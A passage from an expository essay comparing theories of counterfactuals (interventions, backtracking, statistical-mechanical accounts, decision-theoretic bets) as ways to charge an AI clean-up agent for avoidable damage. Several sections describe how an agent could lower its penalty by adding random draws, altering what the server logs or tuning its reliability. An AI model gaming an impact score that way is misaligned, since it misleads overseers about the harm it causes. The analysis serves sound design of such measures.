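The model gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose the designer says that Q takes a different value in the counterfactual run with probability f, and R with probability g, independently. Given that the agent does nothing, the expected loss is

6 × (1 − f)g / (f + g − fg)

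| f (disk) | g (seed bit) | Expected counterfactual loss | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

In the last row, both variables are drawn again, regardless of what happened. The charge therefore depends on two numbers that the designer has to make up and that don't describe any mechanism on the server.

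An agent could also exploit the closeness rule. Suppose its policy is to clean up whenever the disk is nearly full, A := Q. It would then have held back only if the disk had been different, and the charge is 16. Now suppose it adds a random draw that lets the clean-up go ahead 999 times in 1,000. Its behaviour barely changes, but if the closeness rule counts a different draw as a smaller change than a different disk, the charge falls to 10. The agent has improved its score by changing the counterfactual term, with almost no benefit to the server. Under an intervention, the charge is 10 for either policy, so the agent gains nothing by adding the draw.

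### When people backtrack

If people agreed on which past to imagine, a designer could copy their rule. Psychologists have tested whether people agree, using versions of a firing squad scenario. Anne signals, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot alone would have killed him, and both men always obey Anne. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? If an intervention stops only Bob, Chuck still shoots and Dan dies. Under backtracking, Bob doesn't shoot because Anne gave no signal, so Chuck doesn't shoot either and Dan lives.

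Early results conflicted. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reviews a 2005 study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado in which about 80% of participants answered as the intervention account predicts. In 2010, Lance Rips found that people's judgements about the causes of an imagined change varied with how common those causes were, how they combined and how reliably they worked. An intervention leaves the causes unchanged, so it cannot explain these differences. Rips and Brian Edwards later described devices with four components, arranged like the firing squad. Participants backtracked less when a component had "failed" than when it had "not operated". They also backtracked less when the links between components were unreliable.

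Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions explained part of the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the final effect first, whereas Rips and Edwards let people choose the order, and most began with the first cause. In a replication, 40 participants could also choose the order. For a device whose last component needed both middle ones, 24 of them backtracked and 8 answered as the intervention account predicts.

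In the main experiment, 320 people each judged one device. Half answered about the first cause before the final effect, and half in the reverse order:

| Order of questions | Consistent backtracking | Consistent intervention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
| Effect first | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of participants who backtracked. But about half of the participants gave answers that fitted neither theory, whichever order the questions came in. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people consider one part of a system at a time instead of working out how the whole system would have run.

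*An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2015) proposes a model that covers both habits. Each background variable keeps its actual value with a probability called its stability, and otherwise takes a fresh random value. The person reasoning can treat the antecedent as an intervention or as an observation. In the paper's example, someone cooks bacon on 90% of occasions, and the bacon sets off a smoke alarm 90% of the time. Nothing else sets it off. One day the bacon is cooking and the alarm sounds. If somebody had disabled the alarm (an intervention), the probability that bacon was cooking is 90% with zero stability, and approaches 100% as stability approaches 1. If the alarm had merely been silent (an observation), the probability is 47% with zero stability, and approaches 50% as stability approaches 1. Lucas and Kemp tested the model on six new experiments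 and four by Rips, and found that it matched people's judgements better than several rivals, including Pearl's.

In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026) modelled the answers of the same 320 participants, adding the assumption that people often treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined situation. They fitted each model to seven of the eight experimental conditions and tested it on the eighth. The average prediction error (lower is better) was 64.6 for backtracking with remembered answers, 72.2 for interventions with remembered answers and 83.2 for random guessing. Navarre and colleagues conclude that people may always backtrack, but often only as far as an unobserved cause, such as Bob ignoring the order. Nothing else they can see then changes, so the result looks like an intervention, as in the first row of the table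 for X, Y and Z. The evidence comes from one set of abstract devices, and a model that fits it well may not describe how people reason about real accidents.

These experiments don't give designers a fixed rule to copy. They do give investigators a reason to be careful about what they ask first, because a witness who has just been asked why an agent might have held back may estimate the avoidable damage differently from one who is asked about the damage straight away.

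### More than one answer

A critic can object that a method that returns 3, 4 or 3.5 for the same question has not answered it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that counterfactual questions are ambiguous, and that interventions also resolve the ambiguity by a choice, which is always to break a law. Their framework makes the choice explicit. It can also include interventions, by giving each equation an extra background variable that either leaves the equation in force or replaces it with a fixed value. The reply is a fair defence of backtracking as an account of what people mean. It is a weaker defence of using backtracking in a training score, because the designer must choose the closeness rule in advance and the agent can learn to exploit it.

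In *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) narrow the choice by backtracking only when necessary. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. To suppose that Tom didn't fall, an intervention keeps him on his feet despite the sudden braking, which may be physically impossible and wouldn't appear in recorded data. It is more natural to suppose that the bus slowed gradually. They look for the smallest change to the antecedent's observed causes that makes the antecedent true, provided every value in the changed scenario is reasonably likely given its own causes. If the antecedent is already likely enough, they change nothing earlier. They want realistic scenarios because machine-learning models predict badly in situations unlike their training data.

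When the seed bit is unobserved, the rule treats doing nothing as natural for the clean-up agent, because the agent does nothing on half of the occasions when the disk is nearly full. The disk therefore stays as it was, and the charge is 10. If the policy is A := Q, the agent always acts when the disk is nearly full, so the rule has to change the disk and the charge is 16. Adding a random draw that stops the clean-up once in 1,000 times doesn't change this charge if the designer sets the threshold for naturalness at, say, 0.01. The threshold blocks the trick described above, but only by charging the agent for six records that the back-up job overwrote.

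### Effects and common causes

A more serious problem is that backtracking can blame an agent for damage its action did not cause, as it does with those six records. The nearly full disk caused both the clean-up and the back-up job, so when backtracking changes the disk to prevent the clean-up, it also prevents the back-up job and blames the agent for that job's damage.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models give the same values for every setting of the background variables, they give the same backtracking counterfactuals, whatever the closeness rule. For example, three models could each have one background variable, U. In the first, U sets X and X sets Y. In the second, U sets Y and Y sets X. In the third, U sets both. X and Y always equal U in all three models, so backtracking cannot distinguish whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or both are only effects of a common cause.

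For a clean-up agent with the policy A := Q, backtracking gives a charge of 16 whether the disk triggers the back-up job (B := Q) or the clean-up does (B := A). An intervention gives 10 in the first case and 16 in the second, a distinction that an investigator needs.

The same insensitivity can be useful, because someone who backtracks needs to know less about what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis, and interventions for predicting the effects of an action. If a bank tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more to get a loan, it has to predict how the extra income will affect the applicant's savings, which calls for an intervention. An applicant who only wants to understand a refusal can backtrack and ask which different circumstances would most probably have led to approval. Similarly, backtracking can help a developer find out why an agent ran a clean-up,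 even if it is a poor way to measure the damage.

Another reply is to hold more of the past fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causes in a way that works with any account of counterfactuals, including backtracking ones. In its example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. If the closest situation in which Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't either, Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. Halpern and Pass can remove this result by requiring the background variables to keep their actual values, or limit it by fixing only some of the earlier variables.

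Dorr's version of backtracking also avoids most of the trouble. If the past had differed only in microscopic details until just before the decision, the disk would still have been nearly full and the back-up job would still have run. A designer can imitate this with a closeness rule that allows changes only to the agent's random draw at the moment of decision. The charge is then 10, the same as with an intervention. But if the policy uses no random draw, the rule allows no changes, and the designer has to override the decision after all.

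## Counterfactuals as probabilities given a coarse description: the statistical-mechanical account

A designer who backtracks has to make up probabilities for changes to the past. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat and disorder by the motion of particles, already includes probabilities. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer builds on the philosopher David Albert's book *Time and Chance* and uses these probabilities to evaluate counterfactuals without miracles. He keeps everything about the present that a large-scale description includes, supposes a different decision, and works out the rest from the laws and the probabilities.

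### Exact states, coarse states and entropy

In classical physics, the exact state of a system consists of the position and momentum of every particle. A coarse state consists of large-scale quantities, such as the temperature and density in each small region. A huge number of exact states fit the same coarse state, and entropy measures how many. An ice cube in warm water has lower entropy than the lukewarm water it turns into, because far fewer exact states look like ice in warm water.

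This explains why ice melts. If every exact state that fits the coarse state is equally probable, melting is almost certain, because nearly all of those exact states lead to higher entropy. But the same reasoning gives absurd results about the past:

1. The basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, as in Elga's reversed film of the frying egg.
2. So nearly all the exact states that fit the coarse state also came from states of higher entropy.
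3. A half-melted ice cube therefore almost certainly formed by itself out of lukewarm water.

This is the reversibility problem. Loewer points out that, by the same reasoning, a photograph of Bill Clinton is more likely to have assembled itself from scattered molecules than to have come from a camera. The written evidence for statistical mechanics would be equally worthless, so the reasoning undermines itself. Adding that the ice cube was larger an hour ago doesn't help much, because the problem returns for any earlier time.

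Albert and Loewer therefore go all the way back to the beginning of the universe. They add two postulates to the dynamical laws, L:

- the Past Hypothesis (PH): the universe began in a particular coarse state of very low entropy;
- a probability postulate (PROB): all the exact states that fit this beginning are equally probable.

Together these give the probability of any event B given any other event A:

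P(B | A) = PROB(B | A & PH & L)

Deterministic laws prevent an exact history from branching, but a coarse history can branch because many exact states fit the same coarse state. When a coin leaves someone's hand, some of those exact states lead to heads and others to tails, and Loewer finds it plausible that each outcome has a probability of one half. Coarse histories branch much more towards the future than towards the past, because they must all share the same beginning and no similar condition restricts how they end.

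The Past Hypothesis also helps explain why we have records of the past and none of the future. A footprint on a beach shows that somebody walked there only if the sand was soft and damp beforehand. A line in a log file shows that a disk was full only if the line wasn't there already. Albert calls such an earlier state a ready condition. We need evidence for each ready condition too, and the chain ends with the Past Hypothesis, "the mother of all ready conditions". Without the two postulates no record would be trustworthy, though they don't guarantee that any particular record exists.

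### A rule for decisions

Let M(t) be the coarse state of the world at time t, including the brain of the person deciding. Loewer's rule is that "If at t I were to decide D, the probability of B would be x" is true exactly when

P(B | M(t) & D) = x

This requires a decision to be a brain event too small to appear in the coarse description but still able to move the body. Several decisions then fit the same coarse state, although the exact state allows only one. Loewer also treats the available decisions as equally likely, which he admits is false but thinks is harmless.

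The rule breaks no laws. The exact past would have been different, as on Dorr's account, but records keep the large-scale past almost certainly the same. Suppose K is a past event that the present coarse state records so well that the probability of its not having happened is one in a billion. For any decision D,

P(not K | M & D) ≤ P(not K | M) / P(D | M)

If D had a probability of one in ten, the chance that K didn't happen is still at most one in 100 million. There are no such records of the future. A tiny difference in a brain can move a hand and, if the hand is on Nixon's button, start a nuclear war.

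Probabilities also make the account less sensitive to freak worlds than Lewis's is. Elga's egg example shows that Lewis's criteria allow worlds with a bizarre past, which Lewis could exclude by adding the Past Hypothesis to the laws. But Loewer suspects that some freak worlds would remain, in which the past is normal, Nixon presses the button, the press leaves no trace, and a second small miracle restores actual history exactly. A single such world would make it false, on Lewis's theory, that there would have been a war if Nixon had pressed the button. On the statistical-mechanical account, such worlds hardly matter, because their total probability is tiny.

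### The charge depends on what the server records

In the clean-up example, suppose the coarse state at the moment of decision contains no record of the disk or the seed bit. The agent does nothing in three of the four equally likely cases, and the back-up job overwrites 6 records in one of those three. The expected loss is therefore 2 and the charge is 16 − 2 = 14, the same as when backtracking draws both variables again. If a log shows that the disk was nearly full, only one of the three cases remains. The back-up job overwrites 6 records in that case, so the charge is 16 − 6 = 10.

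An imperfect record gives an expected loss in between. If a gauge reads "nearly full" and such gauges are right with probability c, whatever the state of the disk, the expected loss is 6c/(2 − c).

| What the coarse state records | Expected loss if the agent does nothing | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variable | 2 | 14 |
| Gauge reading "nearly full", right 90% of the time | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| The disk (Q = 1) | 6 | 10 |
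| The seed bit (R = 1) | 0 | 16 |
| Both | Undefined | Undefined |

If the server logs only the seed bit, the agent could have done nothing only if the disk had not been full, so the rule also makes the agent responsible for the back-up job's damage. If the server logs both variables, no case remains in which the agent does nothing, and the rule gives no result.

The server loses 16 records in every row. The level of description is therefore part of the measure, and a rule that doesn't specify what counts as the coarse state doesn't define a score. An agent that controls the log could also change its charge without saving any records.

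In physics, the exact choice of coarse description usually matters less. Loewer accepts that "coarse state" is vague but thinks many ways of making it precise would work. The coarse state is a natural limit on what people can find out, and most of it makes no difference to any one question. Whether a coin lands heads, for instance, hardly depends on anything outside the toss. But some coarse description is essential. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* argues that, given a low-entropy beginning, the present coarse state screens off the past, so that an intervention now is no longer correlated with earlier events, and that this asymmetry appears only under a coarse description. On a server, whether a seed bit belongs to that description depends on whether a developer chose to log it, not on anything in physics.

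### Antecedents that are not decisions

Many antecedents would change the coarse state itself. If a forest had been on fire at noon, for example, the coarse state at noon would have been different. Loewer therefore goes back to the latest earlier time t′ at which coarse history could have branched towards the antecedent A through an event about as probable as a decision. The chance of B is then P(B | A & M(t′)). In the example of Nixon pressing the button, t′ is the last moment at which he could still have decided to press it. Requiring the event to be about as probable as a decision rules out later times at which only a freak fluctuation could have brought about A.

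This rule has trouble with antecedents that could come about in several ways. A forest fire might destroy the houses if it started in one corner but might not if it started in another, and Loewer suggests averaging over the possible starting points. The latest branching point, like Lewis's latest miracle, is also not always the right one. If a camper's dropped cigarette had nearly started a fire earlier, we would naturally suppose that the imagined fire started then. Similarly, List notes that if your bag had been stolen yesterday, it would probably have happened on a crowded bus in the afternoon, not just before midnight.

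Kutach, in *The Entropy Theory of Counterfactuals*, starts with the place where the antecedent is supposed to hold:

1. Choose the region of space that the antecedent is about, at the relevant time.
2. Change that region so that the antecedent is true, but describe the change only coarsely. Keep the exact state of everything outside the region.
3. Take all the low-entropy beginnings that lead to this altered state, weighted by their probabilities.
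4. The probability of the consequent among these histories is the degree to which one should assert the counterfactual.

Suppose a match that is in its box had been struck. Napoleon would still have ruled France, because the history books would still be there and are very unlikely to have all come about by chance. Someone would also have taken the match out of the box, since that is the only likely way for it to be struck.

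However, Kutach doubts that any low-entropy beginning leads to the altered state if everything outside the region has to match exactly, because a tiny change to a state usually disrupts the history you get by running it backwards, as with Elga's egg. Also, if a hand had opened the box, light from it would have travelled out of the window and changed the exact state elsewhere.

The obvious repair is to allow some changes outside the region, but then someone has to decide how many. Suppose a man decided in the morning not to take the only train to the city. If he were in the city this afternoon, would he take the train home tonight? That may depend on whether he has a return ticket, and he is likely to have one only if we change the morning too. Kutach finds no objective way to balance changing little elsewhere against letting the antecedent come about normally. In practice, we choose a starting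 point that leaves most of the past alone, so Kutach concludes that the theory assumes the difference between past and future it was supposed to explain, except perhaps for very small changes.

### Events that left no record

Since the account relies on records to keep the past the same, unrecorded events are a problem for it. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no trace. Given the present coarse state, its existence is very improbable, whatever anyone decides. The account therefore implies that if you had lifted your left hand instead of your right, Atlantis would probably never have existed.

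Loewer calls this strange but not really unsettling. Atlantis is equally improbable whichever hand you lift, so you can't use your hands to control whether it existed. Kutach treats the same kind of case as a counterexample and concludes that the Past Hypothesis can keep most facts about the past fixed, but not all.

Loewer's defence works for someone choosing between two options, because the same rule applies to both, but not for a score that subtracts a probability-weighted outcome from what actually happened. Suppose a rare fault destroyed 50 records last week and the designer's coarse description contains no trace of it. The actual loss includes those 50 records, but the counterfactual loss includes almost none of them, so nearly all of them count against the agent.

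A designer can fix this by subtracting one expected loss from another, with one conditioned on the actual decision and the other on the do-nothing action. The fault is equally improbable in both cases, so it cancels out. But the fix doesn't help with the unlogged disk, because the disk influenced the decision. If the agent cleaned up, the disk was certainly nearly full, whereas if it did nothing, the probability is one third. The expected losses are 16 and 2, so the charge is still 14.

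Decisions are correlated with the exact past too, but Loewer replies that control also requires knowing which past detail goes with which decision, and nobody knows that. *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus* (Loewer 2020) applies the account to the argument that nobody can act otherwise if determinism is true, since nobody can change the past or the laws. ("The Mentaculus" is Albert and Loewer's name for their approach.) The reply about control is convincing for molecules, but less so for software. A coarse description may leave out an agent's random seed, which is also a detail of the past, and an agent that can read its seed and its own code may be able to work out which decision goes with which seed.

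### Frisch's objections

Frisch (2005), in *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, accepts the explanation of entropy for the sake of argument, but denies that it explains why the past doesn't depend on the present. One objection concerns large-scale antecedents. Suppose a billiard ball is lying in a corner pocket. If it had not rolled in a second ago, would the cue ball have struck it just before? Frisch argues that under a rule that treats past and future alike, we must answer this backward-looking question by holding fixed a later coarse state in which the ball is in the pocket. Given that state, it is very improbable that the cue ball missed, but also very improbable that the ball didn't roll in. The inequality above divides the first probability by the second, so it no longer guarantees a small result. Records therefore justify holding the past fixed when we suppose a different decision,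 but not when we suppose a different large-scale event that they also record.

Loewer avoids this by using an earlier coarse state for such antecedents. He argues that the difference between past and future comes from decisions and carries over to everything else. Frisch asks why decisions should have this special role rather than, say, people's visible actions. This objection is serious for a theory of the direction of time, but it matters less to a designer, who can stipulate that the comparison starts from the earlier state.

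Frisch also doubts that a low-entropy beginning singles out the actual past, because many histories with different low-entropy beginnings might lead to the same present coarse state. Loewer's version of the Past Hypothesis solves this problem for the start of the universe by specifying one coarse beginning, but its defenders still have to show that nearly all histories from that beginning to the present passed through the same large-scale events.

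The open future also depends on the assumption that small differences grow, but they often don't. When someone removes a partition and a gas spreads through a box, almost any small change in the molecules leaves the result the same. Whether a lamp was on last night may make no difference to the coarse state of the room today, yet flipping the switch did turn on the lamp. Frisch concludes that the account covers, at most, microscopic changes in unstable systems. An AI agent's decision fits this description quite well, because engineers have built the computer so that a one-bit difference can determine whether the agent deletes a folder.

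### Decisions that the coarse state already settles

Kutach describes a reliable guard who watches a field and presses a button if he sees an explosion. He sees one and presses it. If he hadn't pressed it, would there have been no explosion? If we change only his brain, the explosion still happens. But he is so reliable that, if he didn't press the button, the most likely reason is that there was no explosion to report. If we replace him with detectors and several back-up systems, it is even harder to insist that they would all have failed.

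Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, gives a similar example in which someone reliably swats a fly whenever one appears. Fernandes objects that Loewer simply assumes decisions are independent of the large-scale past. The assumption excludes reliable responders like these, and it introduces a difference between past and future without explaining it.

Many AI agents are reliable responders. If the clean-up agent's policy is A := Q and the server logs the full disk, the do-nothing action has probability zero and the charge is undefined. On a physical machine the probability isn't quite zero, since a stray particle could flip a bit in memory. But the rule would then compare what happened with what would have happened after a hardware fault, which isn't the comparison the designer intended.

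Fernandes proposes going back to a "branchpoint", the latest time at which the probability of the antecedent was as close as possible to one half. We keep the whole coarse history up to that point, whether or not anything still records it, and work out the probability of the consequent from there. With the original policy, A := Q × R, the branchpoint comes after the disk has filled up, because the seed bit then gives the clean-up a probability of exactly one half, so the charge is 10 even without a log. With the policy A := Q, the branchpoint comes before the disk fills up, and the charge is 16.

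An agent could exploit the move from one branchpoint to the other. Suppose it cleans up a nearly full disk with probability p. If p is at most 2/3, the later branchpoint applies and the charge is 10. Just above 2/3, the earlier one applies and the charge jumps to about 14.5. An agent just above 2/3 could therefore cut its charge by almost a third by becoming slightly less reliable. Fernandes does not recommend using the method to set such charges. It is meant for reasoning about evidence, such as what a friend's absence from a café suggests about her morning, and Fernandes argues that questions about what someone controls need a separate method.

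Loewer's original chapter tentatively offered its rule as one of many possible conditionals that track the statistical-mechanical probabilities. His *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals* (2023) goes further and proposes replacing Lewis's theory with one based on objective probability instead of similarity between worlds. Fernandes reports that Loewer has also defended, in unpublished work, a method much closer to the branchpoint proposal. Its branchpoint is the nearest time, before or after the antecedent, at which the antecedent was most unsettled, so it would treat past and future alike. Fernandes sees no justification for a later branchpoint, because the universe develops in reasonably probable ways only when we follow it forwards in time.

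### Indeterminism at a higher level

List also uses coarse descriptions, but goes further and argues that whether the world is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. Each science has its own states and possible histories. A function σ maps each exact physical state s to the higher-level state σ(s) it produces, and many exact states can produce the same higher-level state. Two physical histories that never share a state can therefore look identical at the higher level for years and then diverge, so at that level more than one future is really possible.

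If Lee Harvey Oswald faced a real choice at the level at which historians describe people, then at that level there is a possible history in which the past and the laws are the same but he doesn't shoot. Laws and Past can then both hold, so the puzzle doesn't arise. It arises only for antecedents that no fork in actual history could have led to.

A critic can reply that this is still backtracking, since the underlying physical histories differ from the beginning. List accepts the point about physics but denies that it matters for a statement about Oswald. He holds that a sentence combining the two levels, such as "if Kennedy had survived, the exact state of the universe at the Big Bang would have been different", strictly speaking has no truth value. This goes further than Loewer, who accepts that the exact past would have been different and denies only that anyone could control it.

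In the clean-up example, the answer depends on which variables belong to the higher level. If they include the disk but not the seed bit, history forks after the disk has filled up. The past stays the same, the back-up job runs, and the charge is 10. This holds even if nobody logged the disk's state, because List keeps the whole higher-level past, not just the part that left records. If the seed bit is included, there is no fork and the puzzle returns. If neither variable is included, some histories without a clean-up lose 6 records and others lose none, so there is no single loss that would have occurred.

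An established science supplies the level of description for counterfactuals about inflation or disease, but the designer of an agent on a server has to write down the list of variables. If the designer writes the list before training and the agent can't alter it, the agent can't change its penalty by changing what the server logs.

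## Bets on the laws, bets on the past, and worlds with predictors

Agents can also use counterfactuals to make decisions. Before running a clean-up, an agent can ask what would happen if it did and if it didn't, then take the better option. A bad rule for answering those questions leads to bad choices, so we can also test the three notions on decisions. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets on which both miracles and backtracking seem to fail.

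### Two bets

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the option whose effects it expects to be best. In one standard version, the value of an option x is

U(x) = Σ Pr(x □→ o) × D(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. D(o) is how desirable o is, and Pr(x □→ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent chose x. The formula doesn't specify how to evaluate that counterfactual.

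Ahmed's paper *Causal Decision Theory* (2013) argues that the theory violates the very principles that motivated it. Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases into two bets with the same payoffs. The first is about whether a miracle ever occurs, and the second is about whether the universe began in state c:

| | No miracle (first bet), or the universe began in c (second bet) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
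| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic. In the first case it is also certain that nothing ever breaks them, and in the second case it is also certain that the universe began in c. It therefore knows that a will pay $10 and b will pay $1, so a looks like the obvious choice.

Suppose an agent that reasons with small miracles faces the first bet:

1. If it in fact takes a, it gets $10. Had it taken b, there would have been a miracle, and b would have paid $11.
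2. If it in fact takes b, it gets $1. Had it taken a, there would have been a miracle, and a would have paid nothing.
3. Either way, b comes out $1 ahead. If the agent expects to take a with probability p, then U(a) = 10p and U(b) = 11p + (1 − p) = 10p + 1.

So the agent takes b and receives $1 instead of $10. An agent that backtracks makes the same mistake with the second bet. If it takes a, it gets $10, but had it taken b, the universe would have begun differently and b would have paid $11. If it takes b, it gets $1, but had it taken a, the universe would again have begun differently and a would have paid nothing.

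Each agent does well on the other's bet. The agent that supposes miracles keeps the beginning of the universe fixed, so in the second bet it compares $10 with $1 and takes a. The agent that backtracks makes the same comparison in the first bet and also takes a.

Keeping the past fixed can lose money even on bets about the past, as Ahmed's own version shows. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on the proposition that the state of the world long ago determined that she would now take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. With the past fixed, Bet 1 is better whatever the past was like, so an agent that supposes miracles takes it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, and she loses $1. An agent that backtracks takes Bet 2 and is certain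 to win $1.

### What the statistical-mechanical rule recommends

Loewer's rule replaces Pr(x □→ o) with the probability of the outcome given the coarse state and the decision. As Holguín and Teitel note, the probabilities of statistical physics cover only histories that obey the laws, so a violation has probability zero whatever else one supposes. In the first case, bet a is therefore worth $10 and bet b is worth $1, so the agent takes a.

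The second bet depends on what kind of state c is. If c is the coarse initial state described by the Past Hypothesis, every history in the calculation starts from it, and the agent again takes a. If c is an exact state, c and the laws together allow only one of the two choices. The probability of c is then r given the choice that c allows, and zero given the other.

- If c allows only a, then a is worth 10r and b is worth 11.
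- If c allows only b, then a is worth 0 and b is worth r + 11(1 − r) = 11 − 10r.

Bet b is worth more in both cases, so the agent makes the same mistake as one that backtracks. The rule is undefined if the coarse state includes a record that makes c certain, because the choice that c excludes then has probability zero. Gallow's agent is certain of c, so if that certainty rests on a perfect record, the rule cannot compare the two bets.

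### A bet on the laws in software

A badly designed score for an AI agent can have the same structure as a bet on the initial conditions of the universe. Suppose a monitor checks whether an agent's program ran as written. Output a scores 10 if it did and 0 if something overrode it. Output b scores 1 if the program ran as written and 11 if something overrode it. In normal use nothing interferes, so output a always scores 10.

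Now suppose the developer assigns credit by rerunning the program, forcing the other output and subtracting the result:

| Agent's output | Actual score | Score with the other output forced | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Training on this credit teaches the agent to output b and earn 1 instead of 10. The credit is wrong because the score depends on whether anyone overrode the program, and the developer's test overrides it. If the monitor ignores the test's overrides, the forced output b scores 1 and the credit for a is 10 − 1 = 9. The developer could also look for a seed with which the program outputs b without being overridden, which also gives a credit of 9. But if the score depended on the seed, that method would run into the problem in the second bet.

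### Are these real decisions?

One reply is that these bets are not the kind of decision causal decision theory covers. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher James Joyce. The theory needs a list of hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's options, and which hypothesis is true must not depend on the agent's choice. Joyce argues that no such list exists for a bet on the past.

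Elga gives a general reason to think this is right. Suppose an agent thinks a deterministic theory is more likely true than not, and can raise its hand or keep it down. It wants to suppose each option without changing its opinion of the theory or the past. If it supposes that it raises its hand, the theory is still probably true, so the past was probably one that leads to raising. If it supposes that it keeps its hand down, the past was probably one that leads to keeping it down. The two pasts cannot both be more likely than not, so the agent must change its opinion of the theory or the past under at least one supposition.

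This may protect causal decision theory from a counterexample, but it doesn't help a developer, because a training algorithm will reinforce one output or the other whether or not the situation counts as a decision.

Dorr replies instead that the situations are too strange for us to judge them reliably. Much also depends on the description of the bet. Gallow credits Dorr with observing that if c means "whatever the initial conditions actually were", a pays $10 in every possible case, so a is better on any view. The puzzle needs an agent that is sure of a detailed description of the early universe, which is far-fetched. But a program's seed is often a number in a file, so a bet on a program's past is much easier to set up.

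### Changing the decision theory

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson keep the counterfactuals but ignore some of them when evaluating options. As Elga describes the proposal, it excludes any combination of act and hypothesis that the laws rule out. In Suzie's case, this could mean excluding her taking Bet 1 after a past that determined Bet 2, and her taking Bet 2 after any other past. That leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

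This method isn't meant to handle bets on the laws by itself. For those, Williamson and Sandgren suggest two other repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One is to describe the bet with terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. The other is to allow impossible worlds, in which, for example, the past and the laws are the same but the agent acts differently. A developer can easily specify such a world as a forced run in which the monitor's record still reads "ran as written".

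### Gallow's way of keeping both

Gallow would rather change the theory of counterfactuals. For the first bet, Gallow uses a causal model with variables for the choice, whether there is a miracle, and the winnings. The choice doesn't affect whether there is a miracle, so changing the choice to b leaves "no miracle" in place and b pays $1. A second model, which replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial conditions, gives the same result for the second bet. An agent that uses these models takes a both times.

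This account gives up Closure, the principle about combining counterfactuals, because no model can contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together. Gallow's models need variables that don't overlap and can take their values independently, for reasons unrelated to determinism. If a die lands on 5, for example, the result is both high and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate causes of a win would imply either that the die would still have been odd had it not been high, or that it would still have been high had it not been odd, and neither seems true.

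Gallow makes a related point about control with a coin that you could have flipped but didn't. You couldn't have made it land heads, so you had no control over whether it didn't land heads, and the same is true of tails. But you did control whether it landed neither way, because flipping it would have made it land one way or the other. So you can control whether two things are both true without controlling whether either one is.

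The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. The last is the most relevant to scoring. Suppose someone offers you a deal that pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs you $1 if there is. Under Gallow's theory, you should accept it, and you should also accept a similar deal on the initial conditions. But the theory doesn't clearly settle whether to accept a single deal that combines the two and pays $2 when both conditions hold, because no model covers it. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept the parts and not the whole.

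Gallow answers in the comments with the coin example, in which you take a bet by flipping the coin. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, and the same for tails, but it is foolish to pay for a bet that it lands neither way. So bets that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable when combined, if taking the bet affects the result. The example doesn't show that this also happens with bets on the laws and the past, and Gallow admits to being undecided. A designer can copy Gallow's method for a score that depends on only one of the two, but for a score that depends on both, someone still has to decide what the forced run counts as.

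### Newcomb's problem and copies of one program

Predictors raise a similar difficulty without any bets on physics. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

An agent that supposes a miracle or an intervention holds the contents of the box fixed, so taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

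Backtracking can favor either choice in Newcomb's problem. If the imagined change goes back to whatever the predictor examined, the prediction changes too, and taking one box is better. If the change comes after the prediction, as on Dorr's version of backtracking, taking both is better. On Loewer's rule, the money is part of the coarse state even if the agent can't see it, so the agent takes both boxes. But if the predictor is infallible, one choice has probability zero and the rule is undefined.

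People rarely meet such predictors, but *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) points out that they are easy to build for software, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will do. Successful software also usually exists in many copies. Suppose two copies of one program have the same inputs and seed, and each can give up 1 unit of computing time so that the other gains 10. Each ends up with 9 more units if both do this, and gains nothing if neither does.

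Suppose neither copy gives. If a developer overrides one copy and makes it give, the other still keeps its time, and the overridden copy loses 1 unit. Credit based on this comparison trains the program not to give. If the developer instead changes the shared seed or the shared code so that the program gives, both copies give and each gains 9.

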